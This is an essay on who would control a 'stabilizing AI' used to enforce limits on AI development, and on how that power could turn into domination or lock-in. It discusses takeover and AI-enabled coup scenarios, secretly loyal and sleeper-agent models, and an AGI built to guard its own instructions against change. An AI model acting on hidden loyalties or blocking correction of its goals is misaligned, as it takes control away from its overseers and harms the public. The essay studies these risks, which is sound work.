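# Who controls an AI used to enforce limits: legitimacy and the concentration of power

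## What a stabilizing AI is and why a coalition would use one

A stabilizing AI is an AI that its holders use to stop others from building or using AI that could cause a catastrophe. It might watch for forbidden projects, break into their computers, or help its holders act against them in some other way. The enforcing coalition is the group of states, companies or both that controls the system and decides when it acts. No government or company has announced such a system, but the idea dates to at least 2011, and some plans for surviving advanced AI depend on something like it.

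Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that produce a modern system's behaviour, so engineers do not write that behaviour line by line. Nobody can adjust these weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

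Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They think developers are on course to build superintelligence before they solve alignment, and that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would plausibly cause human extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that misaligned AI is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but still counts it as a real risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Enforcement can be justified without more certainty than this, provided the danger is serious and any one of many projects could set it off.

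### Why one reckless actor can be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), with AI as one of several examples. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does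 not claim to have shown that it is true.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, which has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone abhors. There is no reliable way to get states to cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many want money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

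Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain eight thousand who did, and the threat of punishment does little to deter people who are willing to lose everything.

The harm does not require malice either. Bostrom borrows the idea of the "unilateralist's curse" from earlier work. It afflicts well-meaning people who share the same goals but read the evidence differently. If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of taking some unwise step, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that probability is 63 per cent for a hundred actors and above 99 per cent for five hundred. Competition adds to the danger because, as Bostrom notes,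 the leading developer in a race to superintelligence may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

### What it would take to stop everyone

What could be done about this? Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing and much stronger global governance.

Stopping technological development altogether would require ending nearly all inventive activity worldwide, which Bostrom regards as a catastrophe in itself. Narrower restraint, such as discouraging research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium, makes sense but mostly delays the danger.

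Changing people's motives achieves little. Bostrom estimates that even halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows how many such people it would take to ruin civilization with a future technology. It could be one or many thousands. If the possibilities are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, a halving, which is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, would prevent the catastrophe in only about 7.5 per cent of cases.

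That leaves policing and governance, and a general solution would need both. Even perfect policing inside a country wouldn't stop its government from building the dangerous technology itself, and governments could all keep to a treaty while a small group that no police force can find builds it anyway. As an example of what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI software classifies what each wearer is doing and alerts officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom estimates that the scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

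Governments could not build such a system in the hours or days that might separate a dangerous discovery from its use, so anyone who wants the capacity has a reason to build it early. Bostrom stops short of recommending this, and warns that surveillance and world government could both go badly wrong.

### The AI Nanny

Eight years earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had proposed giving much of this work to a machine. Goertzel was worried about the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence improves itself far beyond human understanding, and wanted time to prepare for it. The AI Nanny would be a "mildly" superhuman AGI. It would draw on online and physical surveillance systems across the world and act through a huge force of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and automated building controls. Its builders would give it strong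 inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, help to abolish disease and scarcity, listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals, and give up control within 200 years.

"Mildly" is an understatement. The system Goertzel suggests would be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which most people would call superintelligence.

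The argument for building it has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and to head off the most dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI that could be counted on to bring about a good Singularity.
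5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel marks the fifth premise as normative, meaning that it is a judgement about what is good, while the other four are claims of fact. The fifth premise is also the reason the Nanny is supposed to be temporary. Someone who rejected it could still accept the other four and build a permanent Nanny. The abstract of the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a system that would hold off the Singularity "eternally".

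The fourth premise fits current AI systems least well. Goertzel expected the first AGI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down, and conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be much harder if the designers had only a weak grasp of its inner workings. Companies now build systems that their designers understand only weakly, and nobody can point to the place in a trained model where a rule such as "do not change your goals" would go.

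### Pivotal acts and the hope for a limited AI

A Nanny would govern continuously. Other writers have looked instead for a pivotal act, a single action, usually done with AI, that is large enough to end the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI. The term comes from AI alignment research. *Pivotal act*, a page in the online reference work Arbital, defines it more broadly as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The page illustrates this with a card game in which someone deals from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, some good and some disastrous. Playing a joker that keeps every further ace in the deck would be a pivotal act, but slowing the dealer by 1 per cent would not, because it would change nothing important.

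Most achievements, however impressive, don't meet this standard. Arbital lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as events that would not change the danger. One act that would qualify is using a limited AGI to prevent any hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. The page gives a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technology as a borderline case.

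MIRI (2017) gave the clearest argument that a limited AI could manage this even though nobody can yet align a powerful one. Its strategy statement worked backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to think before making irreversible choices about the long term. That requires first ending the "acute risk period", the years in which an AGI project could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, enough to produce some technology that removes the immediate threat. Developers would want a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the capabilities needed for the job, because each extra capability must also be aligned and could also fail. MIRI later added that it was not proposing minimal effort on alignment, and that developers should make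 safety their top priority as well as keeping the system small.

A limited AI is appealing because nobody has to solve alignment for a mind of unlimited power or settle what the best future looks like. An AI that only had to shut down dangerous projects might also be less capable than the most advanced systems its holders could have built. But Arbital concedes that most interesting tasks need general cognitive abilities, and that systems that are easily made safe, such as Google Maps, cannot perform a pivotal act. An AI that can shut down every dangerous project in the world, including those that states protect, will not be weak. The word "limited" refers only to what the AI might do of its own accord, so its holders could still ask it for anything.

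### Why a coalition and not a company

In a 2017 statement, MIRI said that either a small startup or a large multinational collaboration could build the system. The project would need "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good, and MIRI said that no existing project met all its conditions. In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy, having come to think that governments might act.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted two years later shows why governments seem the natural choice to hold enforcement power. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A halt therefore has to cover everyone, so their coalition, led by Washington and Beijing, would ban the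 largest training runs, monitor smaller ones, and track the specialized chips that advanced AI requires. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition could impose sanctions on states that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects.

A company can do very little of this lawfully. It has no inspectors with a right of entry, no customs officers and no treaties, and the government of the country where it sits could seize its system the day after the company used it. Andrew Critch also raises an objection of principle in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He favours a large change of course for humanity but disputes that one person, institution or AI system should bring it about.

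Scher and colleagues' plan relies on inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, with no AI enforcer. The case for adding one grows stronger as enforcement gets harder. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch more and smaller sites, as well as research that needs hardly any hardware. This is Goertzel's third premise again. A coalition whose human inspectors fell behind would be tempted to let an AI do the searching, and perhaps the disrupting too. Daniel Dewey's *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015) treated international coordination and an AI-empowered project as separate strategies, which a coalition with a stabilizing AI would combine.

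The members need not be the two leading rivals. Max Tegmark describes a strategy gaining ground in American and allied circles, which Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, call the "entente". The argument doesn't require a coalition, either. Bostrom writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower would suffice if it became dominant enough to impose stabilization on everyone else in an emergency. The argument establishes a need for this capacity, but not who should have it or by what right.

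### Where AI stands in December 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also wrote that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, and that one generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next by itself. Progress has been quick since then, and AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

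None of these systems could police the world, but AI has advanced enough that it is now a practical question who would command a system that could. Amodei lists, among other dangers, that a dictator or a rogue company might own the "country of geniuses" and use it to gain "decisive or dominant power over the world as a whole". This could happen even if the AI obeyed its owner completely.

People raised the same problem with Goertzel in 2011, asking how anyone could trust the builders of an AI Nanny not to hide an override that made it obey them alone. Goertzel answered that rivals who suspected a secret password would probably capture and torture the developers to get it, which should deter them from creating one, and that an open, international and democratic project would make a hidden override less likely. Openness might well help, but it still leaves a group of people in charge of a system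 that can find and stop any AI project on Earth, and they could use the same abilities against people doing other things.

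## How the power to enforce limits becomes power over everyone else

Suppose a coalition builds a stabilizing AI that obeys it perfectly, and sincerely means to use it only against dangerous AI projects. It might still end up able to coerce almost anyone. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Enforcement has to work against the strongest actor that resists it.
2. The abilities that let an AI find and disable AI projects also work on armies, infrastructure and political opponents.
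3. A ban on rival AI systems weakens the people who could push back.
4. AI labour frees the holders from depending on other people's cooperation.

If all four hold, little except the holders' own restraint stops them from using their enforcement power to rule everyone else. Each is partly true, and to what extent depends on what the coalition builds and who belongs to it. The argument also assumes that the AI is aligned well enough to do as its holders ask, since otherwise they may not be in charge of anything.

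### The strongest actor that resists

Ordinary policing can let some offenders get away, but a single AI project could be enough for a catastrophe, so the coalition has to be able to overcome the strongest actor that refuses to comply. That gives it enough power to overcome every weaker actor as well. A coalition that can override a nuclear-armed state can override a small country, a company or a protest movement with much less effort, provided the same tools work on them.

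An enforcing coalition needs less power each time a strong state joins. If Washington and Beijing both join, as in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the strongest outsider is far weaker than either of them, so the coalition doesn't have to be able to defeat a superpower. But members can leave. For the limits to survive the departure of its strongest member, the coalition must be able to stop that member too, which takes nearly as much power as if the member had never joined.

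Stopping a project can also take less force than defeating the state that protects it. A saboteur who secretly corrupts a training run doesn't have to fight the army guarding the building. But sabotage works best the first time. Afterwards the victim knows what happened, rebuilds behind better defences and perhaps retaliates, and the coalition has to be able to stop the project again. So a coalition facing an unwilling great power needs something close to the power to coerce that state generally. A coalition that most of the world has joined could manage with much less.

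### From AI projects to other targets

An AI that enforces limits has to find forbidden projects and stop them, and both skills could be useful elsewhere. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to share the model with selected organisations, reports that it had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

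The model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since fixed both.

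These attacks work the same way whatever the machine is used for. A server in a forbidden data centre may run the same software as one in a hospital or a ministry, so an AI that can seize the first can probably seize the others. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, developers would struggle to build an AI that is very good at breaking into AI projects but can't break into other systems.

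*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some of a country's autonomous weapons and take control of others. But soldiers' rifles can't be hacked, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that current military systems are neither autonomous enough nor common enough for such an attack to produce a coup.

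Hacking a government's systems gives the coalition the ability to threaten that government, which is different from ruling. Shutting down a tax office's computers, for example, does not make anyone pay tax. But a government that cannot keep its power grid running without the coalition's permission has a strong reason to do what the coalition wants.

### A detector, a blocker and a disabler

How well enforcement abilities transfer to other targets depends on the tool, as three imaginary ones illustrate.

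A detector that only reports searches satellite images, electricity records and chip sales for signs of a secret training run and shows its holders where to look. It cannot stop the run, so its holders still need inspectors, courts or soldiers to act on what it finds. But they could also use its reports to spy on commercial rivals or to choose which data centres to bomb in a war. If nobody else can see the evidence, they could accuse an innocent country or keep quiet about an ally's project.

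How easily a detector can be turned against other people depends largely on the data it reads. One that reads electricity meters is of little use against a dissident, but a search of private messages that finds a hidden AI researcher can also find a journalist's source.

A blocker that works only on registered chips would act directly. Suppose manufacturers build a lock into every advanced AI chip, so that the chip runs large jobs only with a current licence from the coalition. Whoever controls the blocker could withhold licences from a country whose trade policy they dislike, let their own companies run jobs that they forbid to competitors, or shut down AI chips that an enemy's army relies on. The threat grows as economies come to depend on AI. In a country where AI runs the hospitals and banks, losing the licences could be as damaging as a blockade. Still, the blocker has no effect on older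 computers, unregistered chips or people. Its victims would probably know who had cut them off, and some could make their own chips with enough time and money.

A disabler that can reach any computer gives its holders the power to attack almost any modern institution, as well as to stop any AI project. It is designed to break into other people's well-defended computers and stop them from working. Its holders could black out a city, freeze a bank's payments or cut a general off from the troops just by changing the list of targets. They might be able to deny responsibility, since computers also fail by accident.

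A coalition might prefer to use only the detector or the blocker, but whether it can depends on how much resistance it meets. The detector is enough if governments close the projects it finds, and the blocker is enough if nobody can obtain unregistered chips. But if a hostile state fills a bunker with unregistered chips and refuses to shut it down, the coalition must tolerate the project, send in its armed forces or build the disabler.

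A stabilizing AI that was less capable than the best systems developers could build would probably be less likely to escape its holders' control. The danger from the holders themselves depends more on the range of things the AI can do than on its overall ability. An AI that is mediocre at everything except breaking into computers would give them many more options than one that reads electricity meters brilliantly and does nothing else.

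Power is also relative, so if the coalition succeeds in banning every stronger system, its "less capable" AI becomes the most capable one in use. Limiting the AI therefore narrows what its holders can do to others, but weakens them substantially only where they still need outsiders to act, as they might with the detector. Even then, the limit offers little protection if the coalition has its own armies or keeps enough chips to train a stronger AI later.

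### What a ban does to everyone else

Forethought argues in its coup report that if everyone had access to the same powerful AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use their own systems to resist. A ban on rival systems removes that check. It also makes defence harder, because people barred from using advanced AI to find flaws in their own software are easier targets for someone who is allowed to use it.

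Events in 2026 suggest that an exclusive ability lasts for months when competitors are free to catch up. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By September, OpenAI had announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The two companies' measures may not match exactly, so this is a rough estimate. An effective ban would stop competitors from trying to catch up.

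The coalition's lead over everyone else depends heavily on whether the ban also binds its own members. If they freeze their own research, the lead stays roughly where it was. If they exempt themselves, perhaps because they need a better AI to catch better-hidden projects, the lead grows every year. Outsiders would keep their armies, factories and in some cases nuclear weapons, which would be enough to resist a coalition with a modest lead.

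They might not be enough against a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain such an advantage. Its supporters expect AI to take over the work of AI research. A developer's progress would then depend mainly on how good its existing AI is, so the leader would keep pulling away. The leader could turn its advantage into weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to strike back.

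Amadori and colleagues add that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and that this would make its dominance permanent. A stabilizing AI is also meant to stop all other AI programmes. People who fear misaligned superintelligence could call such a campaign a pivotal act, though its targets could reasonably call it conquest.

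Some supporters of the dominance doctrine hope for a gentler version, in which an alliance of democracies stays ahead and uses diplomacy to bring others into a non-proliferation agreement. Yet the offer would be persuasive partly because the others knew they had lost the race.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. On the paper's account, if alignment is achievable, the project has to decide whose instructions or which written principles its AGI will follow. The most obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to those principles and cases they leave unclear. The board then controls the AGI and, by default, any systems the AGI goes on to build.

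An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. Unless other actors quickly check the project, it gains a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the project might then be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Whether to give power back, for instance by publishing its models, would be the project's own decision.

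How far this goes depends on three conditions:

- **Speed:** how fast AI capabilities improve once the explosion begins.
- **Scale:** how long the rapid progress lasts, and so how capable the resulting superintelligence becomes.
- **Concentration:** how far the project can get without relying on outsiders, such as companies that make its chips.

The more fully these conditions are met, the more powerful the project becomes compared with the rest of the world. Nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. Forethought thinks the evidence cannot rule out high values for all three, but calls its note a work in progress and its list of possible powers speculative.

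A coalition may be able to affect concentration more than any other condition. According to Forethought, a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a project run by one government by threatening war or by withholding parts of the chip supply chain until they get a copy of the AI. A group of governments would be harder to restrain because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it might contain the entire chip supply chain.

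The coalition that could enforce limits most easily would also leave the fewest outsiders able to refuse its demands. Forethought still prefers a coalition to a single government, mainly because the members might restrain one another.

People who reject the dominance doctrine have reason to doubt the whole sequence. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to do much of the work people do now without giving any one country the military technology to prevail over all the others. Forethought itself lists a future in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. In that future, nobody gets a decisive strategic advantage from AI alone.

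This would make a world government less likely, but enforcement harder. A coalition without a large lead might be unable to stop a determined great power, and would have to rely on consent. A supporter of a stabilizing AI cannot easily claim both that it could shut down any project on Earth and that its holders would be too weak to dominate anyone, unless nearly every strong state has willingly joined the coalition that holds it.

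### Doing without people

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's coup report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. They estimate that if AI systems match the computational efficiency of the human brain by 2030, a company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Robots could eventually do physical work too, including that of soldiers.

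This part of the case fits the present least well, because armies, police forces and power stations still depend on people. But an enforcing coalition might be able to do without most of those people sooner than a government could. A disabler might need only a few operators, whereas a treaty that relies on inspections needs inspectors, drivers, translators and local officials, many of whom would notice if their targets changed from data centres to newspapers.

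A coalition can coerce outsiders without full automation. Colonial empires, for example, ruled foreign peoples with the willing help of their own citizens. Replacing human cooperation with automation matters most for people inside the coalition, who could otherwise stop their leaders by refusing to take part.

The report is mainly about this internal danger. It uses "AI-enabled coup" to mean a seizure of power by a small group, or even one person, with the help of AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Such a coup could happen in an established democracy. The report identifies three risk factors.

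One problem is AI that is openly loyal to its leaders. Suppose an army replaces some of its soldiers with robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want this kind of obedience, and a crisis makes it easier to get. The same pressure would apply to a stabilizing AI. If a dangerous project could finish within hours, officials will want a system that acts when they tell it to, and they will see a delay for legal review as a risk.

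Secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated rules, is harder to spot. If AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on to the next, until a compromised system reaches the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models with goals that stay hidden until there is a chance to act on them. In 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought that building a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system would still be very difficult, because the work would involve too many people for it to go unnoticed. They expected it to become easier as AI took over the work.

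They also worry that auditors will miss a secret loyalty because their AI is weaker than that of the company they are auditing. An enforced ban could make this worse. If only the coalition may hold advanced AI, independent auditors will have nothing comparable to use when examining the coalition's systems.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use powerful abilities. Forethought expects high costs, faster progress and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading projects. Inside each project, executives or officials could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds of security or productivity, while AI replaced the employees who would once have needed access too. An ordinary company might concentrate access this way gradually and without planning to, but an enforcing coalition would do so from the start, because a stabilizing AI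 works only if the people it is meant to stop don't have an equally powerful one.

The three factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI can use it to hide secret loyalties, or to get advice on persuading an army to accept robots that obey one person. The report illustrates this with a fictional American programme called Project Prometheus, which centralises AI development in the name of national security. Its director is lawfully appointed and has a plausible fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. The director replaces the researchers with obedient AI systems, has those systems build a hidden loyalty into later models, and eventually uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

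A real plot might need much less, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when their leaders kept other forces from intervening. However, according to the report, the first two dangers require governments or armies to have adopted AI widely, and all three require far more capable systems than existed in April 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think safeguards could make the risk very low if people began work on them at once.

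### Exclusive access in 2026

In 2026 a few companies and officials already controlled abilities that most of the world lacked. Project Glasswing was the clearest case. Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. It shared the model with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries.

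Anthropic had good reasons to restrict access. Most of the new partners had software so widely used that, by Anthropic's estimate, a major attack on it could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic also chose the partners and set the security requirements that new ones had to meet. Organisations outside the programme had to wait, possibly while Anthropic already knew about flaws in their systems. Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be better suited to run the work. In October, Anthropic moved to three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

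By then the United States government had shown that it could overrule the company. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of national security risks, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Two weeks later it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) cites a Commerce Department letter that Reuters had seen. The government's intervention supports Forethought's view that a company is unlikely to rule the world while its government can still step in. It also moved the decision about whom to trust from Anthropic to officials.

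A second case concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

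Anyone who learned to exploit such weaknesses might be able to read other people's private messages, including old ones. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The NSA both breaks codes and protects American networks, so a discovery that helps with one task may help with the other. There is no public evidence that the agency has used the findings to spy on anyone.

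Few people knew the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing but could not yet share everything. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies had good reason to withhold their methods, which could have helped attackers, but this left everyone else relying on the word of the people who had them.

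*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private dealings between AI companies and the government since the summer, without naming sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

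Two companies made similar discoveries separately, which is evidence that no project is far ahead of all the others yet. But both companies, and Google, are subject to the same government. Officials were using ordinary state power, without a stabilizing AI, to influence which AI research went ahead, largely in secret. VandeHei considers this "smart, proactive thinking", and it may have been, but the public cannot judge because the government has not said which models it held back or why.

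## How a temporary enforcer could become permanent

People who propose a stabilizing AI usually want its power to end. Goertzel wanted the AI Nanny to give up control within 200 years, and MIRI wanted a limited AGI that would give humanity time to think. A coalition could sincerely promise to give up power and still never do it. Its leaders might come to like the power, or they might build a system that nobody, including themselves, could switch off.

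*Entrenchment* is the process by which holders of power make themselves very hard to remove. *Lock-in* is a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct them. A dictator who jails every rival for forty years, but whose regime collapses within months of the dictator's death, has achieved entrenchment without lock-in. Lock-in can also occur without entrenchment. For example, a coalition might replace its officials every four years while its AI blocks any change to the rules the founders gave it, so that the rules outlast every official.

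In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill finds lock-in awkward to define. Defining it as a state that nobody can leave excludes rulers who could change course but never will, whom he regards as some of the central cases. He borrows a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. The rise of either the United States or China to world dominance could count, even if the winner's system of government kept changing afterwards. For people living under an enforcing coalition, though, it makes little difference whether the leaders cannot change the rules or never do.

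### What used to bring rulers down

MacAskill thinks the fall or transformation of every past empire is only weak evidence that no coalition could last forever. A roulette ball also moves unpredictably, but it always settles in one slot. Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes afterwards. Rebellions, foreign enemies, new inventions and their own mistakes also upset their plans. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles, perhaps within years or decades.

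He is not confident that this will happen. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely possible futures differ in how good or bad they are, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would set off very rapid technological progress. But an enforcing coalition would have some of the necessary tools from the start, because it would need them to enforce the limits.

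Surveillance is the most familiar of these tools. A coalition looking for secret AI projects has to notice small groups of people who communicate privately and raise money quietly. An opposition movement looks much the same in its first months. Revolts often depend on unhappy people finding out how many others feel as they do, so a government that can identify the first few dissidents may be able to stop a revolt before it grows. Bostrom warns that better methods of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. Surveillance might also deter people from becoming dissidents at all. Bostrom thinks that people who believe someone is recording everything they do might become guarded and conventional.

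Good behaviour at first does little to guarantee good behaviour later. Bostrom quotes a 2013 passage by Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect that law scrupulously for years. But the cameras would be difficult to remove, and a later government, or the same one in a panic, could use them against the public. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He admits that his own idea of developing intrusive surveillance in advance and leaving it mostly unused has this problem.

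Rulers with good surveillance still need someone to act on what it finds. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, and Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three of the country's "nuclear briefcases". The coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament, whereas obedient machines might have. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. That regime would have no disloyal generals or succession crisis, and could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

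MacAskill argues that after AGI, most new minds will probably be artificial, and whoever makes them will choose their preferences. A ruler could then have a population that sincerely supports the regime and doesn't need to be watched. An enforcing coalition could not do this in its early years, when it would still depend on human staff. But staff who objected to its orders would have to refuse before the coalition replaced them.

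A regime that crushes all opposition at home can still be brought down from abroad. Other countries can invade it, shelter its exiles, or show its people that life could be different, as West German television did for viewers in East Germany. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way to live. The coalition would pose the same risk without governing the world if it stopped outsiders from building anything that could challenge it, which is close to its official task. MacAskill says several separate powers could also become permanent if defence became so much easier than attack that none of them could disturb the others.

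### An AI that guards its own instructions

The members of a coalition might still change their minds, unless they had given the AI instructions they could no longer alter. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI enough power to succeed, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text was unclear. The robots would also watch for anyone building disloyal machines.

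The dominant power would store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so no single attack could destroy it. An AI that keeps learning might drift from its original goals, so the power would reload the original from time to time and use it to check the later versions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

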